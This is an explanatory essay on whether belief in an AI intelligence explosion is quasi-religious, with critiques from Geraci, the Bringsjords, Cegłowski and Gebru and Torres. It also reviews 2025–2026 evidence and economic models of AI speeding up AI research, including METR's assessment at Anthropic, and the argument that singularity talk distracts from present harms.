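Kurzweil fits this pattern almost perfectly. He has kept boxes of papers belonging to his father, who died in 1970, in the hope that an AI will one day use them to recreate him. Geraci thinks that writers like Kurzweil and Moravec took familiar religious themes from the culture around them, which gave their books authority. He doesn't suggest that either is secretly a Christian, since nearly all these writers reject the God of the Bible. His account plausibly explains the religious imagery in their books, but Good's argument contains hardly any.

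Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, also looked at how far the ideas had spread. When he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed Moravec's or Kurzweil's claims. He then surveyed robot hobbyists, found through the website robots.net and elsewhere, and 30% had read at least one of the books. People who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually interested in the subject, and many readers don't believe what they read. Geraci accepts that most Western robotics research doesn't depend on these promises.

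Geraci contrasts the West with Japan to show that religion affects how people think about robots. In Shinto, a traditional Japanese religion, objects as well as people can have spiritual power, and when Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them. Japanese writers on robots were less inclined to predict an apocalypse. But Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so the contrast can't show that religion is the cause. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, made superintelligence a company goal and described a future stage in which AI improves itself. He may have got the idea from America, but he evidently didn't need a Christian upbringing to find it persuasive.

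### Is it a leap of faith?

A harsher charge is that believers have no good reason for their belief. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) classify the ways a person might come to believe in something momentous that nobody has seen. A rationalist requires an argument, an empiricist requires direct observation, and a fideist believes without evidence or even against it. They try to refute the arguments for the singularity, then add that observation counts against it, because a bright toddler could easily outdo any computer in conversation. They conclude that the singularity is at best "a religious view of the lowest order".

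The comparison with a toddler no longer supports this case much. Anyone who counted the lack of machines that can hold a conversation as evidence against the singularity should count their arrival as at least a little evidence for it, even though such machines are not an intelligence explosion.

"Fideist" also seems the wrong word, as readers objected in the forum thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*. Chalmers gives premises and defends them. If they are false, he has made a mistake, but being convinced by a bad argument isn't the same as relying on faith. Whether the argument is bad depends on the returns to research, bottlenecks and physical limits, and classifying believers can't settle how any of these work.

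The strictest form of the test would also rule out far too much. Astronomers expect the Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. They can't prove this mathematically, and nobody has watched it happen, but it is hardly a matter of faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord also allow for weaker forms of rationalism, which require only a sufficiently strong argument. Those are much fairer, but many scientific forecasts would pass them, and the singularity might too.

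The full paper appeared in 2012, with Paul Bello as a third author and a reply from Vinge. Vinge thought pure rationalism was of little use outside mathematics, and that people planning for an uncertain future should instead consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. He didn't mind if some of the people involved had a little faith, since entrepreneurs without any would fail less often but also invent less.

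### The idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, was more worried about people who trust their own arguments too much. His talk in Zagreb, published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), still finds readers, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised it approvingly.

In his twenties, Cegłowski used to drive home through the dark forests of Vermont listening to a radio show about conspiracies and the paranormal. Sometimes he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade, and he gets the same feeling from reading about superintelligence.

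He therefore recommends looking at a strange idea in two ways. If people in funny robes come to your door and say a UFO will arrive in two years, you can take the inside view and examine their arguments, which might be so good that you can't answer them. On the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you conclude they belong to a cult.

From the outside, Cegłowski thinks, belief in superintelligence looks like "Religion 2.0". The machine is all-knowing and all-powerful, and is either benevolent or the Devil. Believers say that everyone must act now, and they need money. He also counts four ways in which the machine might make people immortal:

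1. It could invent medicine that keeps the body young.
2. It could scan a brain and run the mind on a computer.
3. It could reconstruct dead people from records and other people's memories of them.
4. If we already live in a simulation, it could persuade whoever runs the simulation to restore a backup.

Taking the outside view is sensible for someone who can't judge an argument, but the result depends on what they compare the idea with. They could compare it with failed cults or with early warnings about nuclear weapons. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs. A year later he thought of a chain reaction that might make them possible, although Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had just dismissed atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard went on to ask for secrecy, money and urgent action, and from the outside he too looked like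 a clever man misled by science fiction.

Cegłowski's opening example supports the inside view. Before the first atomic test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it wouldn't. Nobody could have learned this by studying the personalities of the people who were worried. Cegłowski also offers inside arguments, such as that Stephen Hawking, for all his brilliance, couldn't talk a cat into a carrier. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (Gray, 2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses those arguments in detail before turning to the social ones.

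Cegłowski also compared AI risk to string theory, because both were fun to think about and impossible to test with the technology of the time. That complaint was fair in 2016, but it is weaker now that researchers can measure how much AI speeds up AI research. Cegłowski took part of his advice about distrusting persuasive arguments from the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote that he used to be convinced by one crackpot history after another. Alexander later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

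### Eugenics and the escape from death

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the belief to politics more than to theology. They argue that the drive to build human-level AI comes from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which aimed to "improve" humanity by controlling who had children. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Most hope for people or machines with far greater abilities than ours. Gebru and Torres think many of the eugenicists' prejudices survive among people building AI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps these people avoid responsibility for the harm their systems do.

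Transhumanism and research on general AI have historical links to eugenics and to claims about race and IQ. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society in 1959. The first draft of "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about GPT-4, took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement that also made claims about average IQ differences between racial groups.

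Such links can't show that a forecast is wrong. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the idea of correlation, which scientists still use because it works. The history matters more when judging values. If someone plans to replace humanity with something "better", it is reasonable to ask what they mean by "better" and who would lose out, but a prediction that machines will speed up research doesn't depend on the answers.

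In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to several of the movements, disputes the genealogy in a different way. Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions, such as that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the future. But they reach opposite conclusions. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while Marc Andreessen thinks people will die if it is delayed. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in elections. Someone can also worry about AI without wanting to live for ever or settle other galaxies. Globaia, in its summary of the TESCREAL paper, similarly notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views the paper describes.

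The science journalist Adam Becker puts death at the centre of his explanation. In his book *More Everything Forever* (2025), he describes an ideology of technological salvation that turns every problem into an engineering problem, makes money for its believers, and lets them hope to escape all limits, including death. According to Religion News Service, he also believes that people who expect superintelligence to destroy humanity serve the same interests as those who expect it to solve all our problems.

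Wanting to escape death clearly matters to Kurzweil, but Armstrong and Sotala found little sign in the predictions they collected that it influences most forecasters. It is also an odd explanation for Yudkowsky's belief, since he expects superintelligence to kill him.

### What believers do

At least one person has tried to found a religion based on AI. In 2015 the engineer Anthony Levandowski set up Way of the Future, whose stated purpose included the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", according to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). It drew far more interest from journalists than from worshippers, and he closed it a few years later. The same paper describes "AI successionists", who are willing to let digital species replace humanity as we know it. Some of them make careful arguments and oppose human suffering.

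Jasmine Sun, a journalist who calls her work an "anthropology of disruption", has met people with views like these. She goes to AI industry parties and conferences in San Francisco and interviews people off the record. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, she remembers a man who called people monkeys and thought superintelligent AIs were more deserving. She didn't think this belief was common in the laboratories. People tell her opinions they would hide from a survey, but nobody else can check the conversations, and she can't say how many people agree.

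She told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that many people in AI seemed to hold a more worldly belief, that anyone without shares in a leading company will have no economic power in the future. Unlike the flying-saucer believers who gave up jobs and possessions, these people want both, because they expect the world to go on.

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about AI come in clusters, as religious beliefs do. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 5. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while academics and engineers both averaged more than 3. Those who thought human-level AI was too distant to worry about also tended to give similar answers to other questions. Friends may adopt one another's opinions, but some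 of these opinions also follow from others. For example, a person who expects no human-level AI for a century has little reason to worry about it today.

Fisher and Severini point out that singularitarianism eventually fell out of fashion as a named movement, though it still influences how technical experts think. This counts a little against the idea that a devoted community keeps the argument alive, because the community largely broke up or changed its interests, and people outside it took up the argument.

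Many people who believe in the singularity don't want it to happen. On 1 September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, with a chalkboard on which he called on the company to stop the race to general intelligence (Morgan, 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). Fear is common in religion too, and a hunger strike takes devotion, but people who believe that God has decided to end the world don't usually try to dissuade him.

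A survey by the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues suggests that this difference matters. Nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans surveyed believed the world would end in their lifetime, according to the Manchester Times' *1 in 3 think apocalypse will happen in their lifetime*. The researchers also measured how soon people expected the end, whether they thought humans or supernatural forces would cause it, how much control they felt they had, and whether they feared or welcomed it. People who expected humans to cause the end soon were more likely to support drastic action against threats, including technological ones. Those who expected God to cause it were less likely to support prevention, according to Particle News' *Study finds apocalyptic beliefs widespread in North America*.

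The survey covered the general public, not believers in the singularity, and a correlation can't show that one belief causes the other. But the survey suggests that "apocalyptic" describes two different attitudes. Reichstadter and the AI safety researchers have the attitude that leads people to try to prevent a disaster.

### Objections from historians

The argument over whether modern hopes are religion in disguise is much older than the dispute about AI. In 1949 the philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was a secular version of the Christian belief that history is heading towards salvation. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that the two beliefs have different structures. In the Christian story, something from outside breaks into history and ends it, whereas progress comes from what people are already doing, and those who believe in it expect it to continue.

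Blumenberg's distinction separates ideas of the singularity fairly well. Good's loop is progress in Blumenberg's sense, because it begins with ordinary engineering and continues by the same means, only faster. Vinge's horizon, beyond which our models no longer work, is closer to the Christian story. Kurzweil uses charts of progress to predict something very like heaven, which may be why both sides of the debate find him a convenient example.

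Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, makes a related distinction between apocalypse and extinction. An apocalypse gives history a meaning, because it rewards the good and punishes the wicked. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to find meaning in it. His book *X-Risk* (2020) describes how people could take extinction seriously only after they stopped believing that the universe would always preserve what is valuable. On this account, worrying about extinction is partly a result of losing religious faith. In an essay quoted by the blog New Savanna (2024), he also pointed out that AI safety advocates want to avert the event they predict.

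The answer also depends on the definition of religion. Geraci uses one from the historian David Chidester, for whom religion is the way people work out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Almost anyone who thinks seriously about superintelligence is doing that, including people who think it impossible. The religious studies scholar Inken Prohl also uses a broad definition in *AI and Religion* (2026), arguing that AI has become a religion because of how people discuss it, although they don't worship machines. These definitions are useful for studying how a belief gives people hope or purpose, but much less useful for deciding whether the belief is reasonable, since they apply to reasonable and unreasonable beliefs alike.

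Some religious people reject the label as well. Lincoln Cannon, a founder of the Mormon Transhumanist Association, thinks the singularity is compatible with religious views but not itself a religion (Cannon (2011), in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*). Brennan notes that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and jokes about being "all for religion" if a community working for a better world counts as one.

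Believers' readiness to change their minds is better evidence of whether their belief is religious than the imagery they use. People convert to and from religions, but seldom because of new measurements, whereas the AI Futures Project has moved its forecast dates in both directions as new measurements came in. Horvitz came to take an intelligence explosion seriously after years of reassuring people about AI, while Torres, once a longtermist, moved the other way.

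### Faith in human uniqueness

Sceptics can hold beliefs on faith too. In 1950 Turing listed objections to the idea of thinking machines. He called one of them "heads in the sand". It held that the consequences would be dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. He suspected that this feeling was especially strong among intellectuals, because they value thinking more than other people do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't consider the objection worth refuting and thought consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

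The 2012 version of the Bringsjords' paper supposes, for the sake of argument, that human minds can perform computations that no ordinary computer can. If so, AI might never match them. The supposition shows that Chalmers's first premise isn't certain, though he never said it was. But anyone who firmly believed the supposition on so little evidence would be a fideist by the paper's definition.

That reply works only against people who think humans are uniquely gifted. Thorstad, for instance, has doubts because of the rising cost of research, not because of any view about the powers of the human mind. Calling him religious would be as unhelpful as applying the label to someone who estimated the same costs and reached the opposite conclusion.

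## Does the evidence of 2025 and 2026 support the idea?

The evidence supports part of the idea. AI systems now do a large share of the work of developing AI, and they have probably sped up progress a lot, at least at Anthropic. It is far less certain that the feedback loop can sustain itself. Some calculations suggest it may be close to strong enough, and others suggest it is several times too weak.

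Until recently nobody could do such calculations with real data, because machines did hardly any AI research. Believers and sceptics can now argue about measurements of the loop Good described.

### How much of the research do machines do?

According to the September GovAI paper that Hinton and Horvitz signed, AI systems completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% by August. The paper also gives AI's share of the code Anthropic approved, which rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. One automated system came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference.

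Anthropic tests how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code run. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. On the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%.

Some of the best evidence against the loop in 2025 was METR's finding that AI tools slowed experienced open-source programmers down by 20%. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that when METR tried again with newer tools, more and more programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to do any of the work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the researchers think their new data understate the benefit.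 They had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part.

The share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would go only 1.35 times faster overall. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because somebody has to check what it produces. Code output is also a poor guide. By the second quarter of 2026 the typical Anthropic engineer was producing eight times as much code as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

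### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A better test is whether the models themselves are improving faster than before. METR investigated this for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they did the work of about two and a half full-time employees, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

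The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 these scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The true uncertainty is wider than that interval. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the interval allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which may make the later increase look bigger than it is. After weighing other evidence, most of the METR team settled on "about twice as fast", but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

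When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible reasons. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, in which case part of the company's apparent acceleration would not be real. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

Including models that Anthropic has not released raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared, with progress otherwise no faster than before. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Someone who follows only product launches could therefore miss much of the change.

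METR also tried to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to create models, as a cause. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but estimated that by October 2026 AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. AI's share alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast if the true overall speed-up is 1.9, but only about 1.3 times as fast if it is 1.4. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no agreed figure, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

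Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR writes that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including key measurements of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help rival developers go faster. That is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgment. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important claim in the assessment, and is among the hardest for an outsider to examine.

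The public and private versions of an earlier Anthropic report show why redactions matter. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

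### Ten times the labour for twice the progress

Twice as much progress requires much more than twice as much research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.) The calculation has three steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on better methods as well as on training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two or three times as fast for overall progress to double.
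2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't change, methods improve with the square root of labour. Making them improve two or three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need still more help to keep up the pace, perhaps ten times the original labour.

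Cotra compares ten times the labour to researchers who live through ten working days for every day that passes outside. Ten times as many employees would not be equivalent, because they would get in one another's way.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, estimating on average that the company's best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and its framing, and because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. The programmers in METR's first experiment, for example, wrongly believed that AI was making them faster.

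Even if the staff describe their own work accurately, they may be running far more experiments but producing only slightly more good ideas. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try many more. An experiment that takes an hour to set up may still depend on a long training run, and many experiments will produce nothing useful.

Believers can cite Cotra's estimate that AI may already be giving Anthropic the equivalent of ten times its researchers' working time, but sceptics can reply that, by the same estimate, this extra labour has only doubled the speed of progress. Cotra assumes that the rate at which methods improve grows with the square root of labour, so doubling that rate again would take another fourfold increase in labour, and somewhat more as the easy ideas ran out.

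Evidence like this has clearly made some people more convinced. In April, when Anthropic suggested that its staff were getting four times as much done, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a fourfold speed-up of all their work very unlikely, but promised in its title a radical change of forecast if it proved true. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, according to Mowshowitz. Cotra considers METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Such evidence can explain why people took an intelligence explosion more seriously in 2026, but not why they did so in 1965 or 2005.

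### Acceleration and explosion

If a company's progress doubles in speed once and stays at the new rate, three years will bring six years of progress at the old pace. If another company's speed doubles every year, the same three years will bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years of progress. Only the second company is close to an explosion, but after one year nobody could distinguish the two by their test scores. METR's data from unreleased models suggest that a lasting increase in speed is more likely than a one-off jump in progress, but they don't establish that the speed is still increasing.

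Even exponential growth need not be explosive. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, gave the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, where the balance grows exponentially but never produces a "wealth explosion" for its owner.

The cause of the acceleration also matters, because companies are still buying chips and hiring people. METR found that training compute had not begun to grow faster, but that doesn't mean it had stopped growing. If AI can speed up progress only while its makers keep adding chips and staff, progress will slow when they run out of money or electricity.

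In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In their basic model, improving algorithms makes further improvements harder to find, because the easiest have gone, though it can also suggest new ideas. Better algorithms also make AI models more capable, so the models do more of the research.

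Economists measure such effects with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose that making algorithms 1% better directly raises the amount of improvement made each month by 0.4%. It also makes models 0.5% more capable, and each 1% of extra capability raises monthly improvement by another 1%. The second effect is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the total is 0.9. Monthly improvement has grown by less than the algorithms have, so progress slows in percentage terms. If each 1% of capability raised monthly improvement by 1.4% instead, the total would be 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1, and progress would speed up by itself.

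A feedback loop with a total of 0.9 still speeds up progress, so METR's finding that AI has sped up research is compatible with a loop that fizzles out.

When Cunningham and colleagues put real data into a fuller version of the model, they found that progress would sustain itself if every one-point rise on the Epoch index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimated from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the gain had been about 9% a point since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs by themselves. Over ten points, 9% compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in productivity, whereas 15% would give a fourfold gain. The estimated gain per point was therefore too small for progress to sustain itself, but it was more than half of what was needed. The researchers call this a rough calculation. They found ample evidence that the figure had been rising,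 and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Why do the calculations disagree?

GovAI's paper is more favourable to an explosion than this economic model. It relies partly on estimates of r, the returns to research effort, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the economic model. A fully automated loop speeds up when r is above 1. Using historical data from three fields of AI research, Ho and Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9. GovAI calculates that if r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation.

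"Nothing else got in the way" is a very large assumption, and the paper identifies four kinds of friction that could make it false. The first is diminishing returns, which r already measures. GovAI finds the evidence on the other three mixed or indirect.

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest models, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, because millions of automated researchers would have to share the same chips. If small experiments reliably predict how large models will behave, the shortage matters much less. Some predictions from very small models already hold at larger scales, but others fail. Data may run short as well. The supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028, though in mathematics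 and programming, models can generate their own training data by attempting problems and learning from the attempts that succeed.

Tasks that are hard to automate could prevent an explosion. If AI can do everything except choose which problem to work on, people will have to choose, and this will hold up the rest of the work. An explosion could still happen if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. GPT-6 still fails at some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days, but nobody has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

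**Slow processes.** A training run for a leading model can take three months or more, however quickly its designers think. Developers can partly avoid this delay by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of starting again, or by making training more efficient, but GovAI found no direct evidence of how much these methods would help.

The paper concludes that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, but that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start one.

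Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and technology forecaster who was early to predict the fall in the price of solar power, is much more doubtful. In September 2026, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he argues that real research is harder than tests suggest, that impressive scores bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace.

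Naam uses the economic model of Cunningham and colleagues but reaches a surprisingly different answer. Their estimate would have to rise from 9% to 15% to reach the threshold, which is less than a doubling. Naam finds the loop five to ten times too weak. If he applied the same threshold, that would mean each point on the index made research only 1.5 to 3% more productive. Much of the difference probably comes from how far one trusts the gains engineers report. Naam relies on data from OpenAI that he thinks show how weak the loop is, and METR's experience with surveys gives him good reason to be wary of self-reports.

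METR's assessment weakened one part of Naam's case. It came out less than six weeks after his essay, which has a section headed "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration". The rest of his case survives, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. A bigger problem for him is that the gains appear to be increasing. He calculated the loop's strength from data on past models, and later models may contribute far more. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

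Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes a position almost exactly in the middle of the debate. Older models of the self-improvement loop treat all research labour as interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

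He therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research it gets from each unit of computing power on those tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot learn the remaining tasks, the speed at which people do those tasks limits the pace of research. The company also has to spread the same chips over more and more work if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient.

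Tadepalli estimated capability from the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length has doubled every four to seven months. By this measure, the returns are 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. The returns on efficiency are 1.07, barely above it, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also ran simulations that varied all the uncertain numbers, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them.

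The chance of an explosion could differ from 49% because the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, which could prevent one. The model also assumes that the returns will stay the same as AI advances.

The table compares the four estimates.

| Estimate | What it measures | Needed for self-sustaining acceleration | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | r, once AI does all the research | More than 1 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
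| Tadepalli | Returns on efficiency and on capability | Both more than 1 | 1.07 and 3.45 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Gain in research productivity for each point on the Epoch index | At least 15% | About 9% |
| Naam | Strength of today's loop, as a share of what it needs | 100% | 10 to 20% |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ho and Whitfill's figures would apply once AI had taken over all the research, while Cunningham and colleagues, like Naam, describe a loop in which people still do much of the work, which slows the loop. A loop that is too weak to cause an explosion today can become strong enough when AI learns the remaining tasks. Someone who accepts this still has to explain why AI will learn those tasks, and why chips or training time will not become the next obstacle.

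The disagreement over efficiency is harder to dismiss. Published estimates of how fast AI software is becoming more efficient differ by a factor of about ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, an explosion never occurred in the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurred in 85% of the runs in the fastest fifth. People who agree about the whole theory can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they started with different historical data.

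### What sceptics now dispute

In November 2026 the philosopher Dan Williams argued that responsible sceptics now largely concede the direction of AI progress but dispute its speed and scale. Naam fits this description well, as do Cunningham and colleagues, if they count as sceptics.

The concession is partly an old one, since Thorstad and most other serious critics already disputed mainly how fast or how far an explosion would go. But sceptics who once granted a feedback loop for the sake of argument can now see one operating. Their objections about speed and scale still matter. Better computer chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades, and nobody calls that an explosion. A person who agrees with Good that machines will improve machines, but expects this to take a century, has rejected the most important part of his claim.

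After the results of 2025 and 2026, sceptics can no longer say that AI is useless to expert programmers, that it can't do research, that the idea of an intelligence explosion can't be tested, or that AI progresses too slowly for the subject to matter in practice. The AAAI panel's confidence in 2009 rested mainly on that last argument.

The objections about diminishing returns, scarce chips and slow experiments still stand, as does the doubt about whether success in AI research will carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" abilities, which help AI to improve AI, from "broad" ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. AI companies can test a new training method on their own machines within days, but a biologist may have to wait months for cells or patients to respond. An explosion in the narrow abilities might therefore change AI laboratories much faster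 than it changes the rest of the world.

This may be one reason people outside the laboratories find the reports so hard to believe. A reader told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he used AI all day in a real job and that "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agreed in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030. Another commentator, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks outsiders underestimate AI because the companies have stronger models than they sell and run them with vastly more computing power.

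Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about an explosion and thinks people will have to wait and see. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not one happens. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, published in November, Smith (2026) also doubts that people worried about AI safety should be arguing about explosions at all.

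The companies already hold much of the missing data, so waiting is not the only way to find out. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The compulsory reporting that GovAI proposes could cover all three. Tadepalli estimates that learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion will occur, while learning everything else in his model would remove only 24%.

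## Does talk of a singularity distract from present harms?

Reading about the end of humanity doesn't seem to make people worry less about the harm AI already does. Nobody has shown that these warnings draw press coverage, money or lawmakers' time away from that harm, but researchers have tested those claims much less carefully.

The distraction argument holds that concern about a future superintelligence diverts attention from harms that are nearer or more certain. Dennett made a version of it in 2015, though he was worried that people would give machines too much authority. Most later critics are concerned about biased decisions, lost jobs, invasions of privacy and false information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a tool used in American hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool was dangerous because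 it worked badly, missing two-thirds of cases and overwhelming doctors with false alarms.

### Four claims, not one

Some critics think dramatic warnings make the public care less about ordinary harms. In 2016 the philosopher Luciano Floridi called belief in the singularity irresponsibly distracting, a preoccupation of rich societies that forget the real evils in the world. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* draws on interviews from 2022 in which experts complained that popular stories about AI distract people from what the technology can currently do.

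In 2024, a group of medical ethicists argued that existential risk attracts headlines and so diverts attention from present problems, such as how to share the benefits and risks of AI fairly.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned in 2023 that putting hypothetical dangers first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

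The best-known statement of the argument, a June 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", is mainly about legislation. It argued that talk of doom encourages countries to race one another, weakens calls for regulation, and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate. *Big bang, low bar* quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee later took a similar view. It thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and didn't want them to distract policymakers, though it conceded that nobody could rule out a catastrophe.

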